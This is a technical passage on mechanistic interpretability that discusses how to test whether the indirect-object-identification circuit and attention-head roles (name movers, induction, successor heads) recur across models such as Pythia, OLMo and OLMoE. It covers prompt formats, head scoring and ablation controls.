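Plain text without a template stays closest to the original experiment, but the model's later training did not prepare it for this use. Another option is to use the template and put the unfinished sentence at the start of the model's own turn, so that "to" is still the last token. The extra markers at the beginning may attract attention, but the roles are the same as before. Asking "Who received the drink?" is the most natural way to use a chat model, but it changes the task, so a failure to find the IOI circuit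 would be hard to interpret.

Bhardia and colleagues used instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2. The first number started at position 3, which leaves room for a start token, "Is" and a space, but not for chat template markers. The prompts must therefore have run as plain text, and the models still scored 98.1% and 99.8%. Bhardia and colleagues do not label their Qwen models as instruction-tuned, so the differences they report between Qwen's circuit and those of the other two families may partly reflect instruction tuning. Running the base versions of Llama and Gemma would help separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of model family.

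Researchers also sometimes choose a different prompt format for each model. To test recall of facts, *Architecture, Not Scale* gave Pythia sentences to complete but gave Qwen2.5 questions to answer, because questions drew out the facts more reliably. Using two formats makes the models' behaviour easier to compare but their circuits harder to compare, since a head that responds to the question format would appear only in Qwen. Researchers who have to use two formats should run both on at least one of the models.

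### Checking the behaviour before patching

Before any patching, the researcher runs the prompts through each model and records three numbers. The preference rate is how often the right name beats the wrong one, and the mean logit difference shows by how much. Top-1 accuracy is how often the right answer has the highest logit in the whole vocabulary. Xu reports these baselines for IOI:

| Model | Preference rate | Mean logit difference | Top-1 accuracy |
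|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 99.8% | 4.00 | 90.4% |
| OLMo 1B | 100.0% | 3.64 | 87.8% |
| OLMoE | 99.6% | 3.95 | 58.6% |
| "GPT-2 124M" | 57% | not given | 13% |

OLMoE can be used to study the circuit despite its low top-1 accuracy. On about 41% of the prompts, its top token was a function word or punctuation mark rather than the wrong name; "the", for example, can naturally follow "John gave a drink to". The circuit claim concerns how a model chooses between the two names, and OLMoE makes that choice as reliably as the dense models and by nearly the same margin as Pythia 1B.

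Top-1 accuracy is a poor measure for later experiments on OLMoE, because an ablation that weakened the model's prediction of "the" would raise it without improving the choice of name. One of Xu's ablations did raise top-1 accuracy by 26 points. The logit difference should be the main measure, with top-1 accuracy reported beside it.

Pythia 1B's results on the task about who lives where are more concerning. Its top-1 accuracy was 49.0%, not far below OLMoE's on IOI, but it gave a higher logit to the right city than to the wrong one on only 73.2% of prompts, with a mean logit difference of 0.39. Because it doesn't reliably favor the right city, it may not have a consistent mechanism for the task.

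*Architecture, Not Scale* uses a lower threshold for IOI, requiring only a positive mean logit difference. Its baselines run from 0.29 to 0.55 in Pythia and from 0.39 to 1.37 in Qwen2.5. At 0.29, the right name is only about 1.3 times as probable as the wrong one, and with an average that small, the model could still prefer the wrong name on many prompts. The figures are also hard to reconcile with Xu's, since the baseline for Pythia-1.4B is 0.41, about a tenth of what Xu found in the slightly smaller Pythia 1B. The two studies used different sentences, which may explain part of the gap, so anyone testing Pythia should try both sets.

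Keeping only the prompts that a model answers correctly can give each model a different test. For factual recall, *Architecture, Not Scale* compared each model's own set of correctly answered facts with the set shared by all the models. Pythia-6.9B's own set had 357 facts, but the set shared by all three Pythia models had only 84. In the two larger Pythia models, the most important heads changed substantially between the two sets. A comparison across families should therefore use the shared prompts and report how many the filter removed.

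### Does GPT-2 small fail the task?

The 57% in the last row of the table, which Xu attributes to GPT-2 small, is far below the 99.3% that Wang and colleagues found. The gap is too large to be due to chance, because the standard error of a 57% rate on 500 prompts is only about two percentage points.

Like Wang and colleagues' results, other tests clearly show that OpenAI's GPT-2 small can do the task. In the run of about 9 million prompts, it preferred the wrong name in only 1.348%. A second LessWrong post, *GPT-2's IOI behavior is defined where the paper's algorithm*, reports that the model preferred the correct name in 95.4% of a smaller set of control prompts, built from eight templates and 16 pairs of names.

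The wording of Xu's prompts is unlikely to explain the 57% rate, since one of the original templates is almost identical: "After [B] and [A] went to the [PLACE], [B] gave a [OBJECT] to". The names are also unlikely to explain it. Failures in the large run clustered on particular names, but nearly all of Xu's 42 names would have to be as difficult as Lisa and Katie to bring the rate that low.

A trailing space is more plausible. The original prompts end at "to", whereas Xu's paper prints a gap between "to" and the closing quotation mark. But the same gap appears in the greater-than template, where it is probably only typography. Xu places the starting year's last two digits at position 7 of that template and the end of the prompt at position 11, which leaves no room for an extra token. Xu gives no token count that would settle the question for IOI. If the space was real, it didn't stop the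 three larger models from ranking the right name above the wrong one on at least 99.6% of the same prompts.

The two figures may come from different models. Xu's companion paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, also includes a "GPT-2 124M". That model has GPT-2 small's architecture, but it was trained with nanoGPT, Andrej Karpathy's open-source training code, on a different collection of web text, FineWeb-10B. If Xu used the same checkpoint for IOI, the 57% was measured on that model rather than the one OpenAI released. This is the most likely explanation, but it is a guess because the IOI paper does not identify the checkpoint.

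Four short runs would test both possible causes, the checkpoint and the trailing space, by giving OpenAI's model and the nanoGPT model Xu's 500 prompts with and without a trailing space. Until someone does this, the 57% should not count as evidence that GPT-2 small lacks the behaviour. Researchers can avoid the same confusion by recording the exact checkpoint and printing the token list of one prompt for each model. They should also run the source model on the rebuilt prompts. If OpenAI's GPT-2 small scores far below 99% on them, the prompts or the code need fixing before the target model's results can be interpreted.

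## Finding candidate heads by their attention patterns

Once the prompts work in the target model, the researcher can search it for heads that might fill each role. Each role needs an attention signature, a measurable pattern that can identify a head in that role regardless of its layer or head number. The researcher scores every head against the signature, 128 heads in Pythia 1B and 1,024 in Llama 3 8B, and keeps those with the highest scores.

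Gidi, Almudévar and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar*, took this approach to verb agreement in five model families. They aligned the parts of each prompt with each model's own tokens, then measured how much of a head's attention from the last position went to the subject pronoun, the verb's infinitive and everything else. They compared languages within each model and did not match heads across models by layer and number.

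### Previous-token, induction and duplicate-token scores

These three roles don't involve names, so random tokens are enough to score them. The researcher takes a block of L random tokens and repeats it once. If A(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j, the scores are averages over the positions i in the second copy:

previous-token score = average of A(i, i − 1)

duplicate-token score = average of A(i, i − L)

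induction score = average of A(i, i − L + 1)

The duplicate-token target is the earlier copy of the current token, and the induction target is the token just after that copy. For example, suppose the block is "cup red seven", so that L = 3 and the input is "cup red seven cup red seven". One head might have these attention weights:

| Attending from | To the previous token | To the earlier copy | To the token after the earlier copy |
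|---|---|---|---|
| Second "cup" | 0.03 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Second "red" | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| Second "seven" | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| Score | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.70 |

A head is an induction candidate if, in a repeated sequence of random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence. In ordinary text, a head might attend to that token because of grammar or meaning, but in random text only the repetition distinguishes it from the others. Random tokens also make the test usable across model families with different tokenizers, since each model can use tokens from its own vocabulary.

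In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) scored heads on blocks of 50 random tokens, leaving out the most and least common 4%. They repeated each block four times and averaged the scores over five blocks. In Llama 3 8B, about 3% of heads scored 0.3 or more, and the highest score was 0.98. A token in the last of the four copies has three earlier targets, and the attention to all three has to be added up. Averaging it would limit even a perfect head to 0.61, which is below the highest score, so they presumably added it.

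*Spectral Probe-Circuits* measures selectivity, which is a head's attention to the target divided by its attention to an ordinary position. The cut-off is 50 for induction heads and 100 for previous-token heads. In the paper's formula, the denominator is the share each position would get if attention were spread evenly. With that denominator, selectivity could not exceed 255 on the paper's 256-token sequences, yet the paper reports about 98 million for head 3.5 of Pythia 1B. The denominator was therefore probably the measured attention to the other positions, which can be almost zero.

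Such a ratio exaggerates small differences. On 256 tokens, a head with 99% of its attention on the previous token would score about 25,000, and one with 99.9% would score about 250,000. Researchers who use selectivity should also report the raw attention.

Researchers should also check whether the list of candidate heads changes with the cut-off. In OLMoE, cut-offs of 30 and 50 select the same four induction heads. In Pythia 1B, a cut-off of 50 selects three heads, 30 selects six and 10 selects eleven.

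### Name-mover and S-inhibition scores

The IOI roles need real IOI prompts. Xu measures each head's attention from the last position, "to", and averages it over all the prompts. If a(IO), a(S1) and a(S2) are the averages for the indirect object and the two mentions of the subject, the scores are:

name-mover ratio = a(IO) / max(a(S1), a(S2))

S-inhibition ratio = max(a(S1), a(S2)) / a(IO)

Suppose one head gives 0.60 of its attention to "Mary", 0.05 to the first "John" and 0.10 to the second. Its name-mover ratio is 0.60 / 0.10 = 6. Another head gives 0.05 to "Mary", 0.02 to the first "John" and 0.40 to the second, so its S-inhibition ratio is 0.40 / 0.05 = 8. The second head passes both of Xu's S-inhibition cut-offs, which are 2 for the ratio and 0.1 for attention to the subject. Xu then ranks the passing heads by their attention to the subject.

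Xu takes the five heads with the highest ratios as name-mover candidates, with no cut-off, so every model yields five candidates even if it has no name movers. A head that gave 0.02 of its attention to "Mary" and 0.001 to "John" would have a ratio of 20, despite hardly attending to either name. A minimum for a(IO), like the one for S-inhibition, would allow the search to return no candidates.

Xu's top five candidates for each role were:

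| Model | Name movers (ratio) | S-inhibition heads (attention to subject) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 13.1 (19.9), 10.6 (9.1), 10.5 (7.3), 10.4 (5.7), 11.7 (4.7) | 12.1 (0.50), 9.1 (0.39), 8.7 (0.32), 12.4 (0.26), 9.6 (0.20) |
| OLMo 1B | 12.9 (4.3), 12.8 (3.8), 12.4 (2.8), 14.1 (2.3), 13.10 (2.3) | 13.3 (0.47), 11.5 (0.29), 11.8 (0.24), 12.1 (0.19), 10.15 (0.17) |
| OLMoE | 12.14 (7.7), 12.3 (4.9), 12.10 (2.3), 11.8 (2.2), 9.1 (2.2) | 13.2 (0.55), 8.2 (0.45), 13.5 (0.43), 13.1 (0.32), 11.13 (0.26) |

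All three models have 16 layers. As in GPT-2 small, nearly all the candidates are in the second half. But S-inhibition heads have to come before the name movers they steer, and in OLMoE, three of the five S-inhibition candidates are in layer 13, after every name-mover candidate. Either those three heads do something else or the list is missing some later name movers.

The S-inhibition score is also broader than the role it is meant to detect. In GPT-2 small, these heads attend mainly to the second "John", but Xu's score counts attention to either mention. Reporting attention to each mention separately would show which candidates match the original description.

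### Testing what a head writes

A head's attention pattern shows where it reads from, but not what its OV matrix writes. In GPT-2 small, name movers and negative name movers both attend to "Mary" but push its logit in opposite directions, so the name-mover ratio doesn't distinguish between them.

The copying test that Wang and colleagues ran on GPT-2 small can. For a name with vector x, it calculates:

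logits = W_U · W_OV · x

W_OV is the head's OV matrix, and W_U is the matrix that turns vectors into logits. The copying score is the percentage of names for which the name itself is among the top five output tokens. The test also works in models where several heads share a value matrix, because each head still has its own output weights, which the researcher combines with the shared matrix to get that head's W_OV.

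A more general version of this test covers the whole vocabulary. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) identify copying heads by the positive eigenvalues of a matrix that gives the effect of attending to each token on every token's logit. The eigenvalues add up to the total of the matrix's diagonal entries, each of which is the effect of attending to a token on that token's own logit. Mostly positive eigenvalues therefore suggest that the head copies tokens in general, not just names.

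The same approach can find heads that transform a token instead of copying it. Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, looked for heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" or "1" into "2". They calculated:

logits = W_U · W_OV · MLP₀(W_E(t))

Here W_E turns the token t into a vector and MLP₀ is the model's first MLP block. A head passes the test for "Monday" if it gives "Tuesday" a higher logit than any other day. The successor score is the share of tokens for which the head passes, across eight kinds of sequence that include numbers, months and letters. Gould and colleagues call a head a successor head if it passes for more than half of the tokens.

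Xu searched for successor heads by attention alone, comparing the last item's attention to itself with its attention to other positions. This produced some odd results. Pythia 1B's top candidate, head 3.5, gave 91% of its attention to the previous token and only 7% to the current one. It ranked first because the other positions shared the remaining 2%, so 7% was large by comparison. The same head scored about 98 million as a previous-token head.

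In OLMo 1B, the top candidate gave 98% of its attention to the current token, as a successor head should. But all five of OLMo's candidates are in layer 0, whose heads run before the first MLP block. The path Gould and colleagues describe passes through that block before it reaches the head, so the candidates can't be successor heads of that kind.

Output-weight scores are also limited, because they measure only the direct path from a head to the logits. Olsson and colleagues describe a head in a 40-layer model that scored 0.85 for attending to the induction target but only 0.20 for copying. When the model translated between English, French and German, this head attended to the matching word in the earlier sentence. They suspect that later layers process its output further. A low copying score is therefore a reason to doubt that a head is a name mover, but it doesn't show that the head is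 useless.

### Which roles recur across models

Induction heads have the best record of appearing across models. Olsson and colleagues defined them by both their attention and their copying on repeated random tokens, and scored the heads of 34 models with up to about 13 billion parameters. Induction heads formed in every model with more than one layer. Their absence from one-layer models is expected, because an induction head needs information about which token came before each position, and a head in an earlier layer normally supplies it.

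Olsson and colleagues tested this explanation by letting models mix each token's key with the previous token's key. With this change, even one-layer models became much better at using earlier context to predict later tokens, as expected if they could now form induction heads.

All 34 models came from Anthropic, and each was trained only once. But other researchers have since found heads with the same attention pattern in Llama 3 8B, Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE, so the pattern doesn't depend on one training recipe.

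Two models can have matching induction scores but build the pattern in different ways. An induction head usually relies on a previous-token head, which changes the induction head's keys. Olsson and colleagues saw evidence of a second method in GPT-2. An earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and the induction head then attends to the token after that copy. This method requires position information in the residual stream, which GPT-2 has but many newer models lack.

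The evidence for successor heads across models is good but less complete. Gould and colleagues found them in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama 2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia-1.4B, head 12.0 scored eight times as high as any other head, so the role was concentrated in one head. In GPT-2 Large, no head passed the test on more than half of the tokens.

Gould and colleagues also tested Roman numerals, which were not among the original eight sequences. The best heads did well in all the Pythia models they tested, which had at least 1 billion parameters, but the original Llama-7B did poorly. Heads in different models can therefore play the same role without handling the same inputs.

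A successor head may also have other functions. Only about 38% of the improvement that head 12.0 made to Pythia-1.4B's predictions on ordinary text came from incrementing. It also helped complete acronyms, such as "OSD" after a phrase ending in "Defense". A successor head found in a new model can increment, but that may not be its main role in the task being tested.

### Matching whole attention maps

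Instead of scoring heads against a role, a researcher can compare them directly. An attention map is the full table of a head's weights, with a row for each position it attends from and a column for each position it attends to. Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020), in *Similarity Analysis of Contextual Word Representation Models*, compared the maps of heads in versions of BERT, GPT-2 and XLNet. One of their measures was Pearson correlation, which is 1 when two maps rise and fall together perfectly. Another was Jensen–Shannon divergence, which treats each row as a probability distribution. For rows p and q with average m = (p + q) / 2, it is:

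JSD(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

KL(p ‖ m) is the sum of p × log₂(p / m) over all positions. The divergence is 0 for identical rows and 1 for rows that attend to entirely different positions.

Both measures require maps with the same rows and columns. If one tokenizer splits a word that the other keeps whole, the researcher has to merge the pieces first. Wu and colleagues added up the attention to the pieces and averaged the attention from them, so each row still summed to one. The researcher also has to remove any start token that only one model uses, then rescale the remaining weights.

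Wu and colleagues matched each head with its most similar counterpart, which allows several heads to share a partner. A one-to-one match gives each head at most one partner and maximises the total similarity. Pythia 1B has 128 heads and OLMo 1B has 256, so at least half of OLMo's heads would have no partner. One-to-one matching is a poor fit for circuits because models can use different numbers of heads for the same role. For example, GPT-2 small has three name movers and Pythia-160M has four, so at least one of Pythia's would not have a name mover as its partner.

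A many-to-many comparison avoids this by comparing groups of heads. Wu and colleagues pooled all the heads in a layer. They found that different models had pairs of similar heads even where the layers as a whole differed. Grouping heads by role would be better for a circuit claim, since a layer usually contains heads with several roles.

Direct matching can reveal a shared pattern that nobody has defined. But it doesn't explain what the pattern is for, so a researcher who already has a claim about name movers should first score the heads on how well they fit that role.

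Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello (2026) show in *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* that whole-model averages are an even worse guide. They studied 67 models from 38 families, with 0.27 to 117 billion parameters. For each head, they weighted the attention to each token by the size of what the head wrote from that token, then combined these values in two ways.

Maiorca and colleagues combined all the heads to get the total attention each token received. To compare models across tokenizers, they spread each token's value over its characters. On the same document, each model's profile had an average correlation of 0.87 with the consensus of the others. When the documents differed, the correlation fell to 0.02, so the agreement depended on the text.

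Combining all the tokens instead gave each head's share of the model's attention. Heads in different models have no natural pairing, so Maiorca and colleagues grouped them into ten bands by relative depth. The profiles from two halves of the documents had a correlation of 0.99 within one model, compared with only 0.37 between models of different architectures.

Models are therefore much more similar in which words matter than in how their heads divide the work. Similarity in which words matter is not evidence of a shared circuit. Maiorca and colleagues also measured how strongly each input token affected the output of Mamba and RWKV-4 models, which have no attention heads. These measurements matched the other models' attention about as well as the same measurements from a transformer did.

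### How first-token attention distorts rankings

More than half of the heads in Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B attend mostly to the first token, which can make unrelated heads look alike. Suppose two heads both give 0.95 of their attention to the first token, and one gives the rest to "Mary" while the other gives it to "John". Their attention patterns have a correlation of 0.996 over those three positions, even though the heads attend to different names, which is the only difference that matters for IOI.

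It can also hide the right heads. If a researcher labels each head by its strongest pattern, a head that attends mostly to the first token gets the first-token label even if it has a second role. Head 11.14 of Pythia-410M, for example, has a selectivity of 287 for the first token and 124 for induction. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* therefore recommends screening every head for the role in question, whatever its strongest pattern. Excluding the first position when comparing attention maps is also worthwhile, although it magnifies noise in heads with little attention left over.

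Removing all first-token heads is risky. Pythia 1B's top name mover and S-inhibition candidates, heads 13.1 and 12.1, both fall into the first-token class on random text. But on IOI prompts, head 12.1 puts half its attention on the subject. It may default to the first token when there is no repeated name. On the task about who lives where, Xu found that removing this class from Pythia 1B's candidates left a set of heads that the model depended on. In OLMo 1B, the same filter removed heads that mattered and kept five that did not.

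No one could have predicted that difference from attention scores, so the search produces only a list of candidates. The list should give each head's raw attention, its output-weight score and any other role it might have. For instance, OLMo's head 12.8 and OLMoE's head 12.14 are candidates for both name mover and induction head. Ablation can then test whether the model needs any of the candidates for IOI.

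## Testing candidate heads by ablation

A head can have the right attention pattern and still contribute nothing to the task. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, found a case in an early checkpoint of Pythia 1B, saved after about 1 billion tokens of training. The heads that would end up as previous-token heads already had a selectivity of 74 for that position, but removing them did not damage the model's predictions. Researchers therefore follow the attention scores with ablation, in three rounds:

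1. Ablate all the candidates for a role together.
2. Ablate each candidate alone.
3. Ablate unions of groups, such as the name movers plus the S-inhibition heads.

After each ablation, the researcher records accuracy and logit difference, then ablates at least ten random groups of the same number of heads from the same layers and measures both again.

Testing heads one at a time is not enough, because one head can compensate for the loss of another. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes a model with 51 million parameters that learned to recall a code word from earlier in a text. Removing four heads together cut its accuracy from 84% to 15%. Removing them individually lowered accuracy by between 1 and 25 points each. These drops added up to 37 points, about half of the joint effect. It also matters to remove heads with different roles together, since one role can compensate for the loss of another.

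### Removing exactly one head

An attention layer concatenates the outputs of its heads and multiplies the result by a matrix called the output projection, which mixes them. To remove one head, the code has to change that head's slice of the projection's input. Changing a slice of the projection's output instead removes part of every head's contribution.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in existing code and measured its effect in GPT-2 small. The task was to continue sequences such as "cup red seven tree. cup red seven" with "tree". Across all 144 heads, the effects from the wrong and right methods correlated at 0.057, and the two methods' lists of the five most important heads did not overlap. A quick test catches the error by checking that the intervention changes only the chosen slice of the input and that removing it restores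 the model's original output exactly.

### What replaces the head's output

Suppose a name mover adds 1 to the logit difference on every prompt and also writes a constant signal that later layers rely on. Mean ablation over prompts with many different names keeps the constant signal, so the logit difference falls by 1. Zero ablation removes that signal too, so the difference may fall further. Counterfactual ablation replaces the head's output with its output from a prompt in which "Mary" repeats. The head then favors "John" by 1, so the difference falls by 2. With a cut-off of 1.5, this head would count as important under counterfactual ablation but not under mean ablation.

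Zero ablation is the harshest of the three, since zeroing even an irrelevant component can disturb later ones. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found that zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain good performance.

Counterfactual ablation replaces an activation with the one from another prompt, so it misses whatever the two prompts share. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows this on a transformer compiled from a known program. One connection in that transformer carries only position information. It belongs to the correct circuit under zero ablation but not under counterfactual ablation, because the positions are the same in both prompts.

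The choice of ablation method can reverse a finding. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) tested whether circuits in Pythia models work better on the band of inputs they came from than on other bands. Under resample ablation, the circuits worked better on their own band in every model. Under mean ablation, this advantage was not statistically significant in any model, and under zero ablation it reversed in Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

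Mean ablation is a sensible default for heads, with a second method as a check. The experimenter also has to choose what to average over. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) averages over 20,000 samples separately at each token position. Averaging across positions would also erase position information. Some conclusions hold under a different ablation method, as Li and Subramani found when they repeated their zero-ablation experiments with mean ablation in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026).

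It is unclear which ablation method produced the IOI results for Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Xu describes the procedure as mean ablation and credits it to *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, but that paper sets the heads to zero. The follow-up study also sets them to zero, and in it Xu warns that a difference between dense and mixture-of-experts models could reverse under a gentler method.

### Matched random controls

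Removing any five heads may do some damage, which a matched random control measures. In each layer that contains candidate heads, the control leaves those heads in place and removes an equal number of others at random.

A single random group of heads can be a very misleading control. In Pythia 1B, removing one random group as a control for the induction heads raised accuracy on repeated sequences from 4% to 36%. With eight more random groups, accuracy averaged 8% and ranged from 0.65% to 28%, and *Spectral Probe-Circuits* found no consistent explanation for the first result. In OLMo 1B, removing the S-inhibition heads lowered IOI accuracy by 32 points, while removing the first random group raised it by 5 points, so Xu called the ratio between the two effects infinite. Over ten random groups, the average loss was 6.6 points, which makes the ratio about 5.

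Ten draws are enough to expose this kind of accident, but they are too few for a strong statistical claim. If k of n random groups do at least as much damage as the candidates, then:

p = (k + 1) / (n + 1)

With ten control draws, the lowest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09. Reaching 0.05 takes 19 draws, and a study that corrects for 12 comparisons needs 239. Measuring effects in standard deviations is also unreliable with few draws. In the follow-up study, Xu used five draws per test. Ablating one group of heads in OLMo 1B raised the loss (the model's prediction error) by 1.85, which was 1.8 standard deviations from its controls. Ablating another group raised the loss by only 1.44, but this was 36 standard deviations from its controls because the five controls happened to be nearly identical.

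The random groups should also exclude candidates for other roles. OLMo's S-inhibition candidates share layers 12 and 13 with four name-mover candidates, so about a quarter of the possible random groups contain at least one of them. Including those groups would make random ablation more damaging on average, so the effect of ablating the S-inhibition candidates would stand out less.

A very large group can leave too few heads for a layer-matched control. In Pythia-2.8B, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* tested a group of 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, which included more than half the heads in 17 layers. The layer-matched control therefore had to reuse 222 heads from the group. Ablating this control destroyed 90.5% of the effect under study, while ablating the group destroyed 97.1%. A control drawn from the heads outside the group destroyed only 2.9%, but it couldn't match the group's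 distribution across layers.

Even a clear win over random heads doesn't show that the candidates have the expected role. Huang picked the five heads with the largest effects on half of the copying prompts and tested them on the other half. Removing one of them lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.41 on average, compared with 0.05 for heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random groups matched that. However, four of the five heads were in the first two layers, and none was among the induction heads of the IOI circuit, although copying a repeated sequence is what induction heads are known for. (Huang built the random groups by averaging single-head effects. This is cheap but misses heads that cover for each other, so a group ablation needs fresh runs.)

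Ablating the same heads also lowered the log-probability of correct answers to addition problems by about 0.27. The extra effect on copying did not clearly exceed that of ablating random heads (p = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Testing the ablation on an unrelated task is therefore a separate check from the random-head control.

Li and Subramani ran such a check on circuits for six tasks in five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For most tasks, removing the task's circuit did more damage than removing random components of the same types. But compared with removing another task's circuit, it did only 0.7 points more damage under one of their two circuit-finding methods and 5.4 points more under the other. These circuits consisted largely of MLP blocks, so small groups of heads may be more task-specific.

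### Xu's four tasks in three models

Xu applied the group test to four tasks in Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. The tasks were IOI, greater-than, successor sequences and variable binding. In the successor task, the model gets five items, such as days or numbers, and predicts the next. Variable binding is the task about who lives where. The successor test had 118 sequences, and the others had 500 prompts each.

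The candidates for each task are the five heads that score highest for attending to the relevant position. In greater-than, for example, that position holds the last two digits of the starting year. IOI has two such groups, the name movers and the S-inhibition heads. Xu also removed each model's previous-token heads (eight in Pythia and OLMoE, nine in OLMo) and its three or four induction heads.

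Before ablation, the three models had similar accuracy on greater-than (99.6% in all three) and successor sequences (76% to 81%). Accuracy on variable binding was 49% in Pythia, 79% in OLMo and 91% in OLMoE. The table gives the change in top-1 accuracy, in percentage points, after each ablation. Brackets show the average change and standard deviation for ten random groups, except in the variable-binding row, where they show the change for a single random group. A dash means that Xu plots the result without giving a number.

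| Task | Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | Previous-token | −82 | +6 | +26 |
| IOI | Name-mover | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| IOI | S-inhibition | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Greater-than | Previous-token | 0 | −0.2 | −6 |
| Greater-than | Task candidates | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
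| Successor | Previous-token | −28 | – | −58 |
| Successor | Task candidates | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |
| Variable binding | Previous-token | −6 | −32 | −38 |
| Variable binding | Task candidates | +37 (−8) | −27 (+6) | −9 (about −6) |

Removing the induction heads cost at most 3 points on IOI.

The previous-token rows have no control of ten random draws, though one of them shows the largest loss in the table. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* lists identical control results for the induction and previous-token groups, even though the groups differ in size and layers, so the previous-token heads probably never had their own control. But there is indirect evidence that Pythia's 82-point loss does not reflect general damage to the model. Removing the same eight heads left its greater-than accuracy unchanged and lowered its variable-binding score by only 6 points,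 less than removing a random group did.

Xu sorts the results into five outcomes:

- **Primary cause.** Ablating the group has the largest effect for that model and task, and at least three times the effect of random heads.
- **Secondary cause.** The effect is substantial, typically at least 10 points, and at least three times the random effect, but another group has a larger one.
- **Correlate.** The heads have the expected attention pattern, but removing them has little or no effect.
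- **Interferer.** Removing the heads improves performance.
- **Null.** The effect is within about one standard deviation of the random average, or at most twice its size.

Pythia's name movers are the example of a correlate. Removing them raised IOI accuracy by 7 points, and Xu suggests that earlier layers settle the answer before these heads run. But when Xu removed the name movers and the S-inhibition heads together, accuracy fell by 53 points, about twice the 26 expected from adding their separate effects. The logit difference went from 4.00 to −0.47, so the wrong name got a slightly higher logit than the right one. This makes Xu's explanation doubtful, because removing ten later heads should not have reversed an answer that earlier layers had settled. The name movers may matter only when the S-inhibition heads are missing, or other heads may compensate for their removal, as the backup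 heads do in GPT-2 small. Xu gives no random control for removing both groups, which make up 10 of Pythia's 128 heads, so some of the extra drop in accuracy may be general damage to the model.

### When removing the candidates helps

Removing Pythia's five candidate heads for variable binding raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%. Removing any one of them alone raised it by 13 to 23 points. The heads had qualified as candidates because they gave 0.30 to 0.40 of their attention to the right city, but they gave almost as much, 0.20 to 0.34, to the wrong one.

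Four of the five heads attend mostly to the first token on other text. Xu argues that they write a default signal that competes with the task, and that ablation removes it. That explanation works for zero ablation, but mean ablation would keep any signal that is the same on every prompt. The missing start token may be part of the problem. Without it, the first token in half of the prompts was the wrong person's name, which could distort these heads' output. Adding a start token would test this.

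Removing heads as a group can also hide differences in their individual effects. In OLMo, removing the five candidates together lowered accuracy by 27 points. Removing them one at a time lowered accuracy by 6, 10 and 17 points for three heads, had almost no effect for one, and raised accuracy by 13 points for another. Without the single-head tests, a researcher would have counted the head whose removal raised accuracy as part of the mechanism.

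### When the margin changes but the answer does not

Removing OLMoE's S-inhibition heads barely changed IOI accuracy (+0.6 points), but the mean logit difference fell from 3.95 to 0.95. "Mary" went from being about 52 times as probable as "John" to 2.6 times. The heads affect how strongly the model prefers the right name, but accuracy changes only when the top token changes. A researcher who recorded only accuracy would have concluded that OLMoE does not use these heads for IOI.

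It is harder to tell how much of that fall in logit difference is specific to the S-inhibition heads, because Xu reports only accuracy for the ten-draw controls. Ablating random heads from the same layers lowered accuracy by 10.6 points on average, more than ablating the S-inhibition heads did, and may have reduced the logit difference too. The results should include the logit difference for every random draw.

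Removing OLMo's greater-than candidates had a similar effect. It lowered the margin between valid and invalid years by 1.98, from about 5.0, but lowered accuracy by less than a percentage point. With accuracy at 99.6%, the margin can shrink a lot before any answer changes. GPT-2 small, by contrast, gets none of Huang's addition problems right, so ablation cannot lower its accuracy.

A single raw logit is not a good substitute for the difference, although Xu recommends it in the follow-up study as the main measure. On ordinary text, removing nine heads from Pythia 1B lowered the right token's logit by 3.00 but increased the loss by only 0.05. Xu takes this as a sign that later layers rebuild part of the missing output. There is a simpler reading, because the loss depends on all the logits z:

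loss = log Σ exp(z) − z(correct)

The loss rose by 0.05 while z(correct) fell by 3.00, so the first term, the log-sum-exp of all the logits, must have fallen by 2.95. The ablation therefore lowered the other leading tokens' logits by nearly the same amount, and a shift shared by all tokens changes neither the probabilities nor the logit difference. Accuracy dropped from 27.9% to 21.1%, so the heads had some effect, but much less than the fall in the raw logit suggests.

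### Early layers weaken the control

All five of OLMo's successor candidates are in layer 0. Removing them cut accuracy from 80.5% to zero, but removing five random layer-0 heads also cut it by 57.5 points on average. Xu explains that layer-0 heads process the input for the whole model, so removing almost any of them is destructive. The candidates may still do something specific, but this test cannot show it clearly because removing random heads also does so much damage, especially when accuracy has fallen to zero.

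Xu attributes Pythia's unstable successor control to layer 0 as well, but the random heads in that control came from the same layers as Pythia's candidates, which are layers 1, 2, 3, 7 and 8. The effects of ablating those random heads still ranged from a 73-point loss to a 1-point gain. The caution must therefore cover the first few layers, not just layer 0.

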